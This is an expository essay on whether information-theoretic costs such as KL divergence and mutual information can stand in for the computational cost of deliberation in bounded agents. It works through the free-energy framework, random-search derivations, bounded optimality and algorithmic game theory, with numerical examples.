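# Whether information cost is a valid proxy for computational cost in bounded agents

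## The information cost, the computational costs, and what "proxy" could mean

Bounded rationality is the study of decision-making by agents that cannot work out the best thing to do. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. In standard decision theory, the agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This ignores the resources the agent uses to find that action. The omission hardly matters for a choice among four options, but a chess position or an investment decision has too many options for any agent to evaluate them all, so a theory of the agent's choices needs to account for its limited resources.

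One family of theories measures the cost of deliberation in units of information. The agent starts with default tendencies, deliberation shifts them, and the cost is proportional to the size of the shift. This measure is easy to write down and does not require a description of how the agent thinks. People dispute it for that omission, because real deliberation uses time, memory and energy, and it is not obvious that a measure that leaves out the process can stand in for any of them.

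### Policies, priors and the price of a change

A policy gives the probability of each action, possibly depending on the state of the world. P(x) is the probability of action x under the policy. The prior, or default policy, Q(x), is the probability of action x before the agent deliberates. The prior may reflect habit or past experience, or be uniform if the agent initially favors no action.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy departs from the prior:

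D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P concentrates on actions that Q made unlikely. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If Q gives probability zero to an action but P does not, the divergence is infinite, which *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) lists among the measure's limitations. An agent penalized for divergence can therefore never choose an action its prior rules out.

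The information-bounded agent looks for the policy that maximizes its free energy, a name borrowed from thermodynamics:

F[P] = Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) D(P‖Q)

The left-hand sum is expected utility and the rest is the information cost. The number α, the inverse temperature, sets the exchange rate between the two, so that one nat costs 1/α units of utility and a larger α means cheaper information. The problem has an exact solution, which Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, take as the agent's optimal choice rule:

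P(x) ∝ Q(x) exp(αU(x))

The agent multiplies each action's prior probability Q(x) by exp(αU(x)), which grows with the action's utility U(x), then divides by Z = Σ Q(x) exp(αU(x)) so that the probabilities sum to one. The free energy at the optimum is (1/α) log Z. The agent acts on its prior as α approaches zero, and always picks the best action as α approaches infinity, provided the prior gives that action nonzero probability.

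Some papers limit the information cost instead of penalizing it. In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), the agent maximizes expected reward while keeping its KL divergence at or below a fixed limit. This yields the same family of policies as the penalty does, because each binding limit corresponds to some value of α.

### An example with four actions

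Suppose an agent chooses among four actions, one worth 1 and the other three worth 0. Its uniform prior gives each action a probability of 0.25. If exp(α) = 9, then α is about 2.197 and the information cost is about 0.455 per nat.

The good action's weight is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and each bad action's weight stays at 0.25. The weights sum to 3, so the agent takes the good action with probability 0.75 and each bad one with probability 1/12. The good action is three times as likely as under the prior, and each bad one is a third as likely, so the divergence from the prior is 0.75 log 3 − 0.25 log 3, or 0.549 nats (0.79 bits). At the given rate per nat, the information cost is 0.25. Expected utility is 0.75, so the free energy is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

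Two other policies show why the agent stops there.

| Policy | Expected utility | KL divergence (nats) | Information cost | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prior | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Good action with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.549 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Good action always | 1 | 1.386 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Removing the last quarter of error would earn another 0.25 in utility and cost another 0.38 in information.

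Now suppose the world has four equally likely states, each with its own good action, and the agent takes the right one with probability 0.75 in every state. Mutual information measures how strongly the agent's actions depend on the state. It is the KL divergence of the policy in each state from the overall action frequencies, averaged over the states. Those frequencies are uniform here, so the mutual information is again 0.549 nats.

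The two measures differ if the same action is good in every state. Divergence from the uniform prior stays at 0.549 nats, but the mutual information is zero because the agent's behavior no longer depends on the state. If the information cost were mutual information alone, it would be zero even for an agent that took the good action every time. The average divergence from any fixed prior equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the overall action frequencies from that prior, an identity restated in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026). Mutual information is thus the smallest average divergence that any state-independent prior could give. *Rational inattention* (Sims, 2005) pointed out that mutual information needs no outside reference distribution, whereas entropy does.

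### Where the objective came from

Simon (1953) addressed the problem before the formula existed. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, proposed a model of choice for "organisms of limited computational ability". Simon's agent examines alternatives one after another and takes the first that meets its aspiration level, which economists now call satisficing. A person selling a house, for instance, accepts the first offer above a price fixed in advance. In two chess combinations about eight moves long, Simon found that a complete analysis required examining only about 100 of the enormous number of legal sequences. The model limits how much the agent can calculate, and Simon did not express these limits in bits.

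Information theory entered the field through macroeconomics. Sims wanted to explain why people fail to use freely available information. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a communication channel of finite capacity. This became the theory of rational inattention, in which people choose what to learn and incur a cost for learning it. According to *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026), mutual information has been the standard measure of that cost ever since.

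In control engineering, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* uses a KL cost to make problems easier to solve, not to represent the cost of computing a decision. The controller changes the probabilities with which a system moves from state to state, and its cost grows with the divergence from the system's uncontrolled behavior. In an example from *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009), the system is a fair coin and heads has a cost of 1; the best controller biases the coin so that heads comes up 27 percent of the time. The KL cost removes the search over actions and makes the central equation of optimal control linear, and therefore easy to solve. For a system moving continuously under random noise, the same cost is the familiar quadratic penalty on control effort.

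That reading comes from Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), they argued that expected-utility theory leaves out the resources an agent uses to find the best action, and they offered the KL term as the missing cost of deliberation. Similar formulas had already been used to represent what a person notices and how hard a controller pushes a system. Later papers repeated the computational reading with little hedging. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) states that "computational resources are quantified as informational cost". *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) interprets the inverse temperature as the number of samples an agent draws before choosing the best one, and so as a direct measure of computational effort. The same reading appears in *Choice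 at Finite Capacity* (2026), where an agent for whom information is free finds its best response "paying nothing to compute it".

Ortega and colleagues state the underlying assumption more carefully. They grant that many factors can limit deliberation, and they assume that all of them can be condensed into the single number α. They argue for this from a few axioms that any cost of deliberation should satisfy.

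### What computation costs

A computational cost is the amount of time, memory, samples, energy or program length used to produce an action. Each of these amounts is meaningful only for a specified machine.

Running time can differ between searches that evaluate the same number of samples. A processor that evaluates one action per step may need four steps to find the good action among the four, while four processors working in parallel need one step plus a little time to compare results. Both arrangements perform four evaluations. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about exhaustive search in general, noting that parallel hardware can reduce the running time for N options to the order of log N, but the search still inspects all N. Using a sample count to measure computational cost assumes that the agent can draw candidates from its prior and check their utility at a fixed cost per draw.

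An agent can use more memory to reduce both the steps it takes and the evaluations it makes. If it has stored the answer in a table, it can look the answer up in one step without evaluating anything, but it has to keep the table in memory, and something had to fill the table in earlier. Program length depends on the programming language, since a single built-in instruction in one language may take a page of code in another.

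A physical argument connects energy to information, but the conversion factor depends on the device. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) imagine a molecule in a box at constant temperature. A piston pushes the molecule into a part of the box where it would have been with probability p anyway. This fixes −log p units of information and takes a proportional amount of work. They say the same holds for turning a coin to heads, closing a door or pointing a train north, except that each device has its own conversion factor, smallest for the molecule and largest for the train. The same number of bits therefore takes a different amount of energy in each case, and calculating that energy requires a description of the device.

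*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) reviews the work of the economist Roy Radner, who treated observation, computation, memory, communication and delay as separate constraints or costs. Sims, who helped bring Shannon's measure into economics, thought bits suited the human capacity to process information that is already available, but he doubted that they measured the cost of investigation. In his example, the head of a drug company might order a clinical trial, commission a focus group on two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand, each investigation yields exactly one bit, whatever it costs.

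### Four senses of "proxy"

The information cost depends only on where the agent started and where it ended up. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020), the latter a founder of this research program, accept such a cost as a "process-independent proxy" for a single varying resource, such as processing time. But if time, memory and power all vary, one number cannot determine how the agent should weigh them against each other without further assumptions about the process. Anyone who claims that information cost is a valid proxy must therefore specify the resource and the machine. They must also define "valid", which is used in at least four senses.

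"Proxy" could mean that information cost is proportional to computational cost, so that on a given machine, twice the divergence takes twice the time or other resource. The term subtracted in the free-energy formula can represent the actual computational cost only if this holds, because the formula weights every nat by the same 1/α. In the four-action example, an agent that always takes the good action would have to use about 2.5 times as much of the resource as one that takes it three times in four (1.386 nats against 0.549). α must also stay fixed across tasks on the same machine. If a researcher fits a new α to each task, the fitted values can match whatever the computational costs turn out to be, and the claim of proportionality is empty.

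"Proxy" could mean that a larger divergence always goes with a larger computational cost, but by no particular amount. Such a proxy can rank decisions by difficulty, but it can't settle how much an agent should think, because that depends on the computational cost of the next step. It also doesn't single out KL divergence. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) treats KL as one member of a large family that also includes the Pearson χ² divergence and the squared Hellinger divergence. All three assign a higher cost to certainty than to 75 percent reliability in the four-action problem, but the ratio is 2.5 for KL, 2.25 for χ², and 3.7 for Hellinger. Gottwald and Braun note that KL is distinct because it adds up correctly when an agent splits one decision into several steps. This is a property of how the information is counted, and it doesn't establish whether any actual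 machine's computational costs add up in the same way.

"Proxy" could mean a lower bound, so that a machine that turns the prior into the policy must incur at least the information cost and may incur far more. Gottwald and Braun compare the theory with thermodynamics and coding theory, which set limits on what any process can achieve but don't supply a process that achieves them. A true lower bound can be a very poor estimate. The agent in the example might learn which action is good by reading it off a card or by carrying out a week-long calculation, and if it ends up 75 percent reliable, the divergence is 0.549 nats in both cases.

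The information cost may be **a device that predicts behavior**, in which case the agent need not incur it in any form. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes an agent that plans to maximize utility but is interrupted partway. To an outside observer, its choices look as if it had been optimizing free energy. Gottwald and Braun offer this "as if" reading as a possible way to avoid an old problem of infinite regress. Maximizing free energy is itself an optimization problem, perhaps a harder one than the original, so an agent that actually solved it would need a further budget for doing so, and so on without end. An agent that merely behaves as if it had solved the problem does not need that further budget.

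A proportional proxy also rises with the cost, but the predictive sense is independent of the other three. A formula could predict choices very well without tracking the time or energy used to make them, and it could track the energy exactly in an agent whose choices it predicts wrongly. Timing an agent or metering its power supply tests the claims about cost, while testing the predictive claim requires records of what agents choose. Those records can also count against the standard formula. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* fits a family of information costs to subjects' choices and estimates the family's index at around 3, whereas mutual information has an index of −1. This index is unrelated to the inverse temperature here.

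## The case that information measures any resource

Researchers who defend the KL term as a cost of thinking argue that any deliberation changes the probabilities of an agent's actions, and that a reasonable cost for such a change can take only one form. Their argument does not start from measurements of time or energy. If they are right, the same formula applies to a brain, a firm and a chip, and can be used without knowing how the agent thinks.

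One argument for this generality comes from physics. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) reasoned that every real decision-maker is a physical system, so it must change something physical, such as the voltage on a microchip, to revise a probability. The work this takes is proportional to the information, as it is when a piston pushes a molecule. This gives the energy an ideal device needs to change one distribution into another, but it does not determine how many steps a program takes or how much memory it uses. Ortega and Braun left the link to time and space requirements for future work.

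They also derived the logarithm without physics, by requiring that a gain in utility depend only on a conditional probability, that gains add up, and that more probable choices be more desirable. Four years later, a larger group placed nearly the same requirements on the cost of a search.

### Searching a heap at random

Ortega and colleagues ask how someone might look for the longest straw in a very large heap. Measuring every straw would take too long, and the heap has no order that would let the searcher rule out whole groups at once. They see no obviously better method than drawing straws at random until one is long enough.

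The model has a reference set B, which contains everything the agent might inspect, and a target set A inside it. The agent draws points at random from B until one lands in A. Each draw succeeds with probability Pr(A|B), so the expected number of draws, E[N], is 1/Pr(A|B). If the target takes up a quarter of the reference set, the agent needs four draws on average. B represents the agent's prior knowledge, because the agent never inspects a point outside it.

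They then ask for a measure of the cost of getting from B to A, and impose three requirements:

- The cost is a continuous function of the probability Pr(A|B) and of nothing else.
- Costs add. If A lies inside B and B lies inside a larger set D, then going from D to A costs as much as going from D to B and then from B to A.
- A more probable target costs less.

Probabilities multiply along a chain of nested sets, so the cost function f has to turn products into sums: f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only the logarithm does this, which gives

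C(A|B) = −(1/α) log Pr(A|B) = (1/α) log E[N]

The information cost is thus proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. A target with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn takes 1,000 draws on average and has an information content of 6.9 nats. A one-in-a-million target takes 1,000,000 draws on average and has an information content of 13.8 nats, so a thousandfold increase in searching only doubles the information cost.

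The logarithm comes from the additivity requirement. The expected number of draws is also a continuous function of probability, and it is smaller for more probable targets, but it is not additive. Suppose B is a tenth of D and A is a tenth of B. An agent that searches D directly for A needs 100 draws on average. An agent that can recognize when it has landed in B, and can then search only B, needs an average of ten draws to reach B and another ten to reach A. Additivity requires the total to be the same by either route, but the staged route takes a fifth as many draws.

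Requiring cost to depend only on probability assumes much of what is in dispute. Two equally probable targets must cost the same, even if the agent can recognize a point of one at a glance but needs an hour's calculation to recognize a point of the other. Ortega and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming, "for simplicity", that evaluating the utility of any option takes a constant number of steps. They also impose no structure on the options, so the agent learns nothing from inspecting one about where to look next. If the options do have structure, random drawing may be a poor method, in which case its cost is little guide to what a better method would need. The two assumptions suit the heap of straws well but a chess player badly, since some positions take much longer to judge than others and a refutation of one move often refutes several more.

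### From the search to free energy

So far the formula gives the cost of reaching a set, whereas the free energy contains a divergence between two distributions. To connect them, Ortega and colleagues represent the prior Q and the policy P as nested sets, with P inside Q. Each action occupies a share of both sets equal to its probability, and deliberating means narrowing Q down to P. The cost of this narrowing splits into two parts:

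C(P|Q) = Σ P(x) C(x∩P | x∩Q) + (1/α) Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) )

The left-hand sum is the average cost of narrowing within each action's share. The rest is the KL divergence times 1/α, which they interpret as a penalty for not knowing which action will result.

A simple procedure called rejection sampling carries out this search. The agent draws an action from its prior and accepts it with probability exp(α(U(x) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the four-action problem with exp(α) = 9, one action is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, so the agent always accepts the good action and accepts a bad one with probability 1/9. It therefore accepts one draw in three, needs three draws on average, and ends up with the good action three times in four, which matches the free-energy formula.

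The whole search has an information content of log 3, or 1.099 nats, of which the KL divergence accounts for 0.549. The other 0.549 comes from the bad actions, which each have a content of log 9 and together make up a quarter of the agent's choices. The even split is a coincidence of these numbers. With exp(α) = 27, the agent takes the good action nine times in ten and needs 3.6 draws, and the divergence makes up 0.951 of 1.281 nats. So even for the machine the derivation describes, the KL term is only part of the logarithm of the search effort, and its share changes with α.

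Ortega and colleagues treat the remainder as utility, defining the utility of an action as a constant minus the action's own narrowing cost. Substituting this into the equation and reversing the sign gives the free energy.

Treating utility as a negative search cost sounds odd for an agent that wants food or money. Ortega and colleagues justify it with revealed preference, the view in economics that a preference is a tendency to choose one thing over another and a utility is only a convenient number for recording that tendency. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, repeats the derivation and is more open about this step. He replaces the cost of each choice with an arbitrary number and treats the negative of that number as a utility. The replacement is harmless for a rejection sampler, because any set of utilities defines a sampler whose costs match them. An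 agent that reaches the same policy by another method has no such match, so the derivation doesn't connect the KL term to any work the agent does.

The search model has an advantage over many measures of effort because the effort it measures depends on how rare good options are, not on how many an analyst lists. Suppose the analyst splits "take the train" into one option for each seat. If the utilities of the sub-options are consistent with the utility of the original, the sampler's chance of accepting a draw stays the same, and so does its expected number of draws. The agent also never has to account for the effort of its own calculations. Ortega and colleagues think doing so would lead to an endless regress.

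The theory's central assumption is that a single number, α, can represent every limit on deliberation. This would be reasonable if time, memory and other resources always traded off against each other at fixed rates, or if only one of them ever ran short. The axioms don't establish either condition, since they determine the form of the cost but leave α free.

Ortega and colleagues concede that nobody knows exactly how their information constraints relate to the standard measures of time and space in computer science. They call extending the framework to programs an interesting challenge. Ortega's 2024 note omits this caveat and describes the cost as "unavoidable" and "universal", from trivial daily choices to complex AI systems. Its derivation is essentially the one from 2015, so the note adds no new argument to support the stronger wording.

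### Decisions as transfers of probability

A later version of the case does not rely on random search. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, assume only that decision-making reduces uncertainty and uses resources to do so. The resource might be the calories a person burns while thinking, the electricity a computer uses, or the number of comparisons, simulations, samples or data points. In Bayesian inference, the number of data points plays exactly the role of the inverse temperature if utility is the average log-likelihood per point.

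The basic unit is the elementary computation, which makes probabilities less equal by moving a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Economists call the reverse operation a Pigou–Dalton transfer, in which a richer person gives money to a poorer one without the two swapping ranks. In the four-action problem, three elementary computations take the agent from its uniform prior to 75 percent reliability, each moving a probability of 1/6 from a bad action to the good one.

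One policy is more certain than another if the agent can reach it from the other by elementary computations, perhaps with some relabeling of the options. Mathematicians call this relation majorization. To test for it, we add up each policy's probabilities from largest to smallest and compare the running totals. One policy majorizes the other if its total is at least as large at every step.

The order does not rank some pairs of distributions. Gottwald and Braun give the example of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). The first has the larger top probability, 0.5 against 0.4, but the second has the larger total for its top two, 0.8 against 0.75, so elementary computations cannot turn either one into the other.

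When the prior is not uniform, Gottwald and Braun first split each option into pieces that are equally likely under the prior, then compare policies on the pieces. A prior of (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) becomes six pieces, one for the first option, three for the second and two for the third. A policy of (1/6, 3/4, 1/12) then gives the first option's piece a probability of 1/6, the second option's pieces 1/4 each and the third's 1/24 each. The more unequal these probabilities are, the further the policy has moved from the prior.

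In this framework, a cost function is any measure that is zero at the prior and rises whenever a policy becomes more certain in the sense of majorization. KL, χ² and squared Hellinger divergence all qualify. They are f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio P/Q over the prior. The definition is very permissive, and the cost of picking one option with certainty from a uniform prior varies widely between measures that satisfy it. Each measure below is scaled so that picking one of two equally likely options with certainty costs 1.

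| Number of options | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Squared Hellinger divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 999,999 | 3.41 |

Each column resembles the running time of a different procedure. Drawing at random with replacement takes a million draws on average to find one option in a million, which is the χ² figure plus one. Repeatedly halving a sorted list takes about 20 comparisons, which is the KL figure in bits. Looking up the answer in a stored table takes roughly the same time however long the table is, and the Hellinger column also levels off. Gottwald and Braun contrast searching a list item by item with halving a sorted one, and say that how uncertainty maps to resource cost depends on the details of the process and on the resource. KL divergence therefore measures time very well for a machine that takes constant time to halve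 its options, but very badly for one that draws at random.

Gottwald and Braun prove that, for a single decision with a fixed prior and fixed utilities, the policies that maximize free energy become steadily more certain, in the sense of majorization, as α rises from zero. Every one of these cost functions must therefore rise with α. In the four-action problem, the agent takes the good action with probability 0.5 when exp(α) = 3, 0.75 when exp(α) = 9 and 0.9 when exp(α) = 27, and every such cost function ranks the three policies in the same order. This supports the claim that information cost rises with computational cost, as long as the comparison stays within one decision problem and the resource depends only on the prior and the policy. It doesn't cover a comparison between two problems with different utilities, such as an easy puzzle and a hard one.

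### Is KL the part no strategy can remove?

KL divergence adds up across the stages of a decision. For example, the cost of choosing a restaurant plus the average cost of choosing a dish there equals the cost of the whole choice. Gottwald and Braun prove that, up to a constant factor, KL divergence is the only continuous cost function that always adds up this way.

They also offer a proof that every f-divergence is superadditive, meaning that making a decision in one go costs at least as much as making it in stages. If so, an agent can often lower its cost by splitting up its decisions, but it can't lower the KL divergence this way. They suggest that KL divergence might therefore be the minimum processing cost that any cost function must include, because no strategy can reduce it. For example, picking one of four options outright would cost at least as much as making two even choices between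 two options, which cost 2 bits in total.

The general claim is false, and the squared Hellinger column in the table is enough to refute it. The cost of picking one option out of four is 1.71 in one step, but 1 + 1 = 2 when the agent picks a pair and then an option within it. The χ² divergence passes this test but fails others. Suppose the prior is uniform over four actions and the policy is (1/4, 0, 3/8, 3/8). The χ² cost is 0.375 in one step, but 0.5 if the agent first chooses between the first two actions and the last two. The proof wrongly extends a result about sums of f(p), where f is the same for any number of options, to divergences from a uniform prior, where the corresponding function changes with that number.

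Neither the proof that KL is the only additive cost nor the result about rising α depends on this step. Only a conditional form of the minimum remains. If deciding in stages never uses more of a resource than deciding in one go, then picking one of 2^k equally likely options uses at least k times as much of it as an even choice between two. Whether that condition holds depends on the machine.

Gottwald and Braun are tentative about the minimum, saying only that KL "might be viewed" this way. They leave open the conditions under which a cost function equals some multiple of KL plus a remainder that is never negative. A lower bound would need that decomposition, but it can't hold for every cost function they allow. On the table's scale, the squared Hellinger cost of choosing one option with certainty from a uniform prior never exceeds about 3.42, whereas the KL cost grows without limit as options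 are added. No fixed multiple of KL can therefore stay below the Hellinger cost for problems of every size.

### The claim that any resource must follow information

Gottwald and Braun state the position most boldly in an earlier paper, *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018). They study groups of agents that divide a task among themselves, and find that hierarchies in which coordinators direct specialists generally outperform other arrangements. To compare the arrangements, they need a common measure of each agent's limits, and they use KL divergence "as a proxy for any resource measure". They argue that any resource "must be monotone in processed information", meaning that processing more information can never take less of the resource, and they take KL divergence to measure the information processed.

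They state this in one sentence without proof, and their 2019 framework allows exceptions. Of the two policies that majorization could not rank, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has the higher KL divergence from a uniform prior, at 0.059 nats against 0.044 for (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A cost based on the sum of 1/p², from a family that the 2019 paper accepts, reverses this ranking, with sums of 36 and 37.5 respectively. So a resource can rise with every elementary computation and still be lower for the policy with the higher KL divergence. The monotonicity claim holds for policies that majorization can rank but is an extra assumption for others.

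Suppose an agent faces one decision with a deadline, and its running time always rises with KL divergence. The deadline then caps the divergence, and the best policy under that cap belongs to the same exponential family as before. A researcher can therefore work out the form of the agent's behavior without knowing how many seconds each nat takes.

This defense does not extend to the agents in the 2018 paper, because the limit there applies to the average divergence over many states of the world. Suppose two states are equally likely. One agent chooses between two equally likely options in each state, using 1 bit each time. Another does nothing in one state and picks one of four options in the other, using 0 bits and 2 bits. Both average 1 bit. If they search by random drawing, however, the first agent needs an average of two draws in each state, while the second needs one draw in one state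 and an average of four in the other, for an overall average of 2.5. The agents use the same average information but do different amounts of work, even though more bits always mean more draws. A limit on average divergence can stand for a limit on average work only if work rises linearly with divergence.

Gottwald and Braun also acknowledge a gap between their theory and theories of the best program an agent's hardware can run. Their agents choose among probability distributions that map inputs to outputs, and the two researchers wrote in 2019 that a search space of programs "would be far more detailed".

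## The case that cost belongs to the program, not the policy

A policy is a map from inputs to outputs, and it doesn't specify how the agent computes them. Many programs can compute the same map, and they may differ enormously in running time and memory use. KL divergence and mutual information depend only on the map and on some reference probabilities, so they assign the same cost to all of these programs. Some computer scientists and economists therefore think that a theory of limited agents should be about programs. On this algorithmic view, only a particular program running on a particular machine has a cost.

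### The best program a machine can run

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian distinguish the agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action, from the program that produces this behavior. A given machine can run only some programs, so it can implement only some agent functions, which Russell and Subramanian call feasible. Computability requires only that some program eventually return the right output. Feasibility also requires that the program run on the given machine and return the output in time.

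A perfectly rational agent would implement the best function of all. In tournament chess on a personal computer, no program can do this, because a program that searches every line to the end of the game loses on time. Russell and Subramanian ask instead for the best program the machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

An agent is bounded-optimal if its program l maximizes V(l, M, E), the expected utility of running l on machine M in environment E. For example, a machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) programs, and if V is the expected tournament score, at least one of them is bounded-optimal. The definition has no separate penalty for computation, because slow computation already lowers V by delaying the agent's actions.

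They prove which program is best for a simple agent that has a set of decision procedures with known running times and qualities. A procedure's quality is the average reward from following its advice. If the deadline is fixed, the agent should run the single best procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, it may do better to run several in turn and follow the best advice it has when time runs out. Suppose three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The highest-quality procedure alone earns 0.21 on average, because it finishes in time only 30 percent of the time. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one earns 0.25, and no other sequence earns more. In a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives,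 an optimized sequence of neural networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

An information cost doesn't depend on how fast a network runs. If two networks make the same errors, the mutual information between postcode and bin is the same for both, even if one takes 2 seconds and the other 7. A defender of information costs could make timing part of the policy, as Russell and Subramanian do in their agent function. But KL divergence would then penalize the agent for answering at times that are unlikely under its prior, so an agent whose prior favored late answers would be penalized for answering quickly.

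One objection to the algorithmic view is that it ties every result to one machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, its worst-case performance is as good as any rival's on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. Complexity theorists also ignore constant factors when they call an algorithm optimal, and Russell and Subramanian show that this kind of optimality is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality.

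### Games in which players pay to compute

In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, instead of a strategy. A complexity function assigns a number to the machine and its input together. This number may represent running time, memory, program size or a mixture. Each player's utility depends directly on these numbers, as well as on everyone's actions.

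Halpern and Pass open with a game about prime numbers. The player receives a random odd number n bits long and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. Under standard game theory, which ignores the cost of computation, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline once the number is long enough, because computing the answer would cost more than the extra dollar.

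Mutual information changes in the opposite direction. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so the right answer becomes more predictable and carries less information. About one in 35 odd numbers of 100 bits is prime, and always answering correctly carries about 0.19 bits. At 1,000 bits it is about one in 350, and the figure is about 0.03 bits. The information cost of perfect play falls by roughly 85 percent, while every known test takes longer to run. (The example has a flaw. Beyond about 2,900 bits, primes are so rare that saying "composite" without looking earns more on average than declining.)

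Halpern and Pass also show that charging for computation can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal chances. Suppose a machine that randomizes costs 2 and one that doesn't costs 1. Each player then does better by switching from random play to a fixed move, but no pair of fixed moves is stable. They prove that an equilibrium exists if randomizing adds no cost, there are finitely many possible inputs, and the players choose among finitely many deterministic machines or random mixtures of them.

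An information cost with a uniform prior gives a different result for the same game. Random play has zero information cost, fixed play has an information cost of log 3 nats, and the usual equilibrium remains. The two theories therefore differ on which behavior takes effort. People find it hard to produce random sequences, which supports Halpern and Pass's theory unless the prior includes people's habits.

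Both theories can explain another of their results. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, standard theory predicts constant defection, yet people often cooperate. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, needs no memory if each player sees that move as an input. A player can beat it by defecting in the last round, but this requires counting rounds. If later payoffs are discounted and the game is long enough, even a small memory cost outweighs the gain from defecting, and tit for tat becomes an equilibrium. An information cost could also have this effect, because defecting only in the last round makes the action depend on the round number.

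An analyst who can set the costs freely in this framework can make any computable strategy the best one. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this and reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be inferior, because switching takes effort. That doesn't establish what the costs are, so an analyst still has to measure them separately. Halpern and Pass suggest one way to do this, which is to show players how many rounds remain and see whether they cooperate less.

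### Choices that no fast program can make

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks which choices a person could make in a reasonable amount of time, rather than assigning a cost to computation. The person might be a shopper facing hundreds of products or an investor trading dozens of assets. Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if a Turing machine can carry it out in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description.

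His main theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no fast method for finding them. Suppose a person maximizes expected utility, chooses tractably and treats the different goods or assets as interchangeable. The person's utility must then be a sum of separate terms:

u(x) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)

An investor who cares only about total income can find the best portfolio by deciding about each asset separately, a habit psychologists call narrow choice bracketing, only if the investor is indifferent to risk. If the investor is averse to risk, no polynomial-time program finds the best portfolio on every menu. Yet if the menu consists of n choices between two options, the answer contains at most n bits whether or not the investor is averse to risk.

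Camara proves a more general version for goods that aren't interchangeable, which allows limited dependence between choices. For instance, a consumer's need for sunscreen and for a winter coat both depend on where they live, so the consumer can plan each purchase for each possible location and then choose the location. Another theorem covers people whose true objectives make choices depend on each other too much for this method. For many such objectives, a person with limited time can't both guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff and behave like an expected-utility maximizer. If the person doesn't have to behave like one, fast methods can guarantee at least half of the best payoff.

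Camara later answered two objections in *Tractable Choice*. The first is that people aren't Turing machines. Camara replies that the theorems require only that people can't quickly solve problems that computer scientists believe to be fundamentally hard. The second is that worst cases may be rare. If a method takes a minute on 99 percent of menus and a year on the rest, a sensible person would give up after a minute and settle for something decent. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. The theorems therefore apply to exact maximizers, and the information-bounded agent doesn't maximize exactly.

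### Equal information, unequal work

Three comparisons show more directly what an information cost leaves out.

Suppose an agent sees n random bits. One policy copies them, and another scrambles them using a one-to-one rule that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings. In both cases the action reveals the state exactly, so the mutual information is n bits, and so is the divergence from a uniform prior. Copying takes about n steps and a tiny program. But there are about 2^19,500,000 ways to scramble 20-bit strings and fewer than 2^L programs shorter than L bits, so nearly all of these scrambles need a program about 19.5 million bits (2.4 megabytes) long.

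A scramble with a short program can also be slow to compute. Cryptographers use functions that seem easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A forum post, *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, gives the example of using a cryptographic hash function's output to guess a feature of its input. A commenter pointed out that the hash is probably not one-to-one, so the example needs a function that is. Computing such a function and reversing it carry exactly the same mutual information, although computing it takes a moment and reversing it might take centuries.

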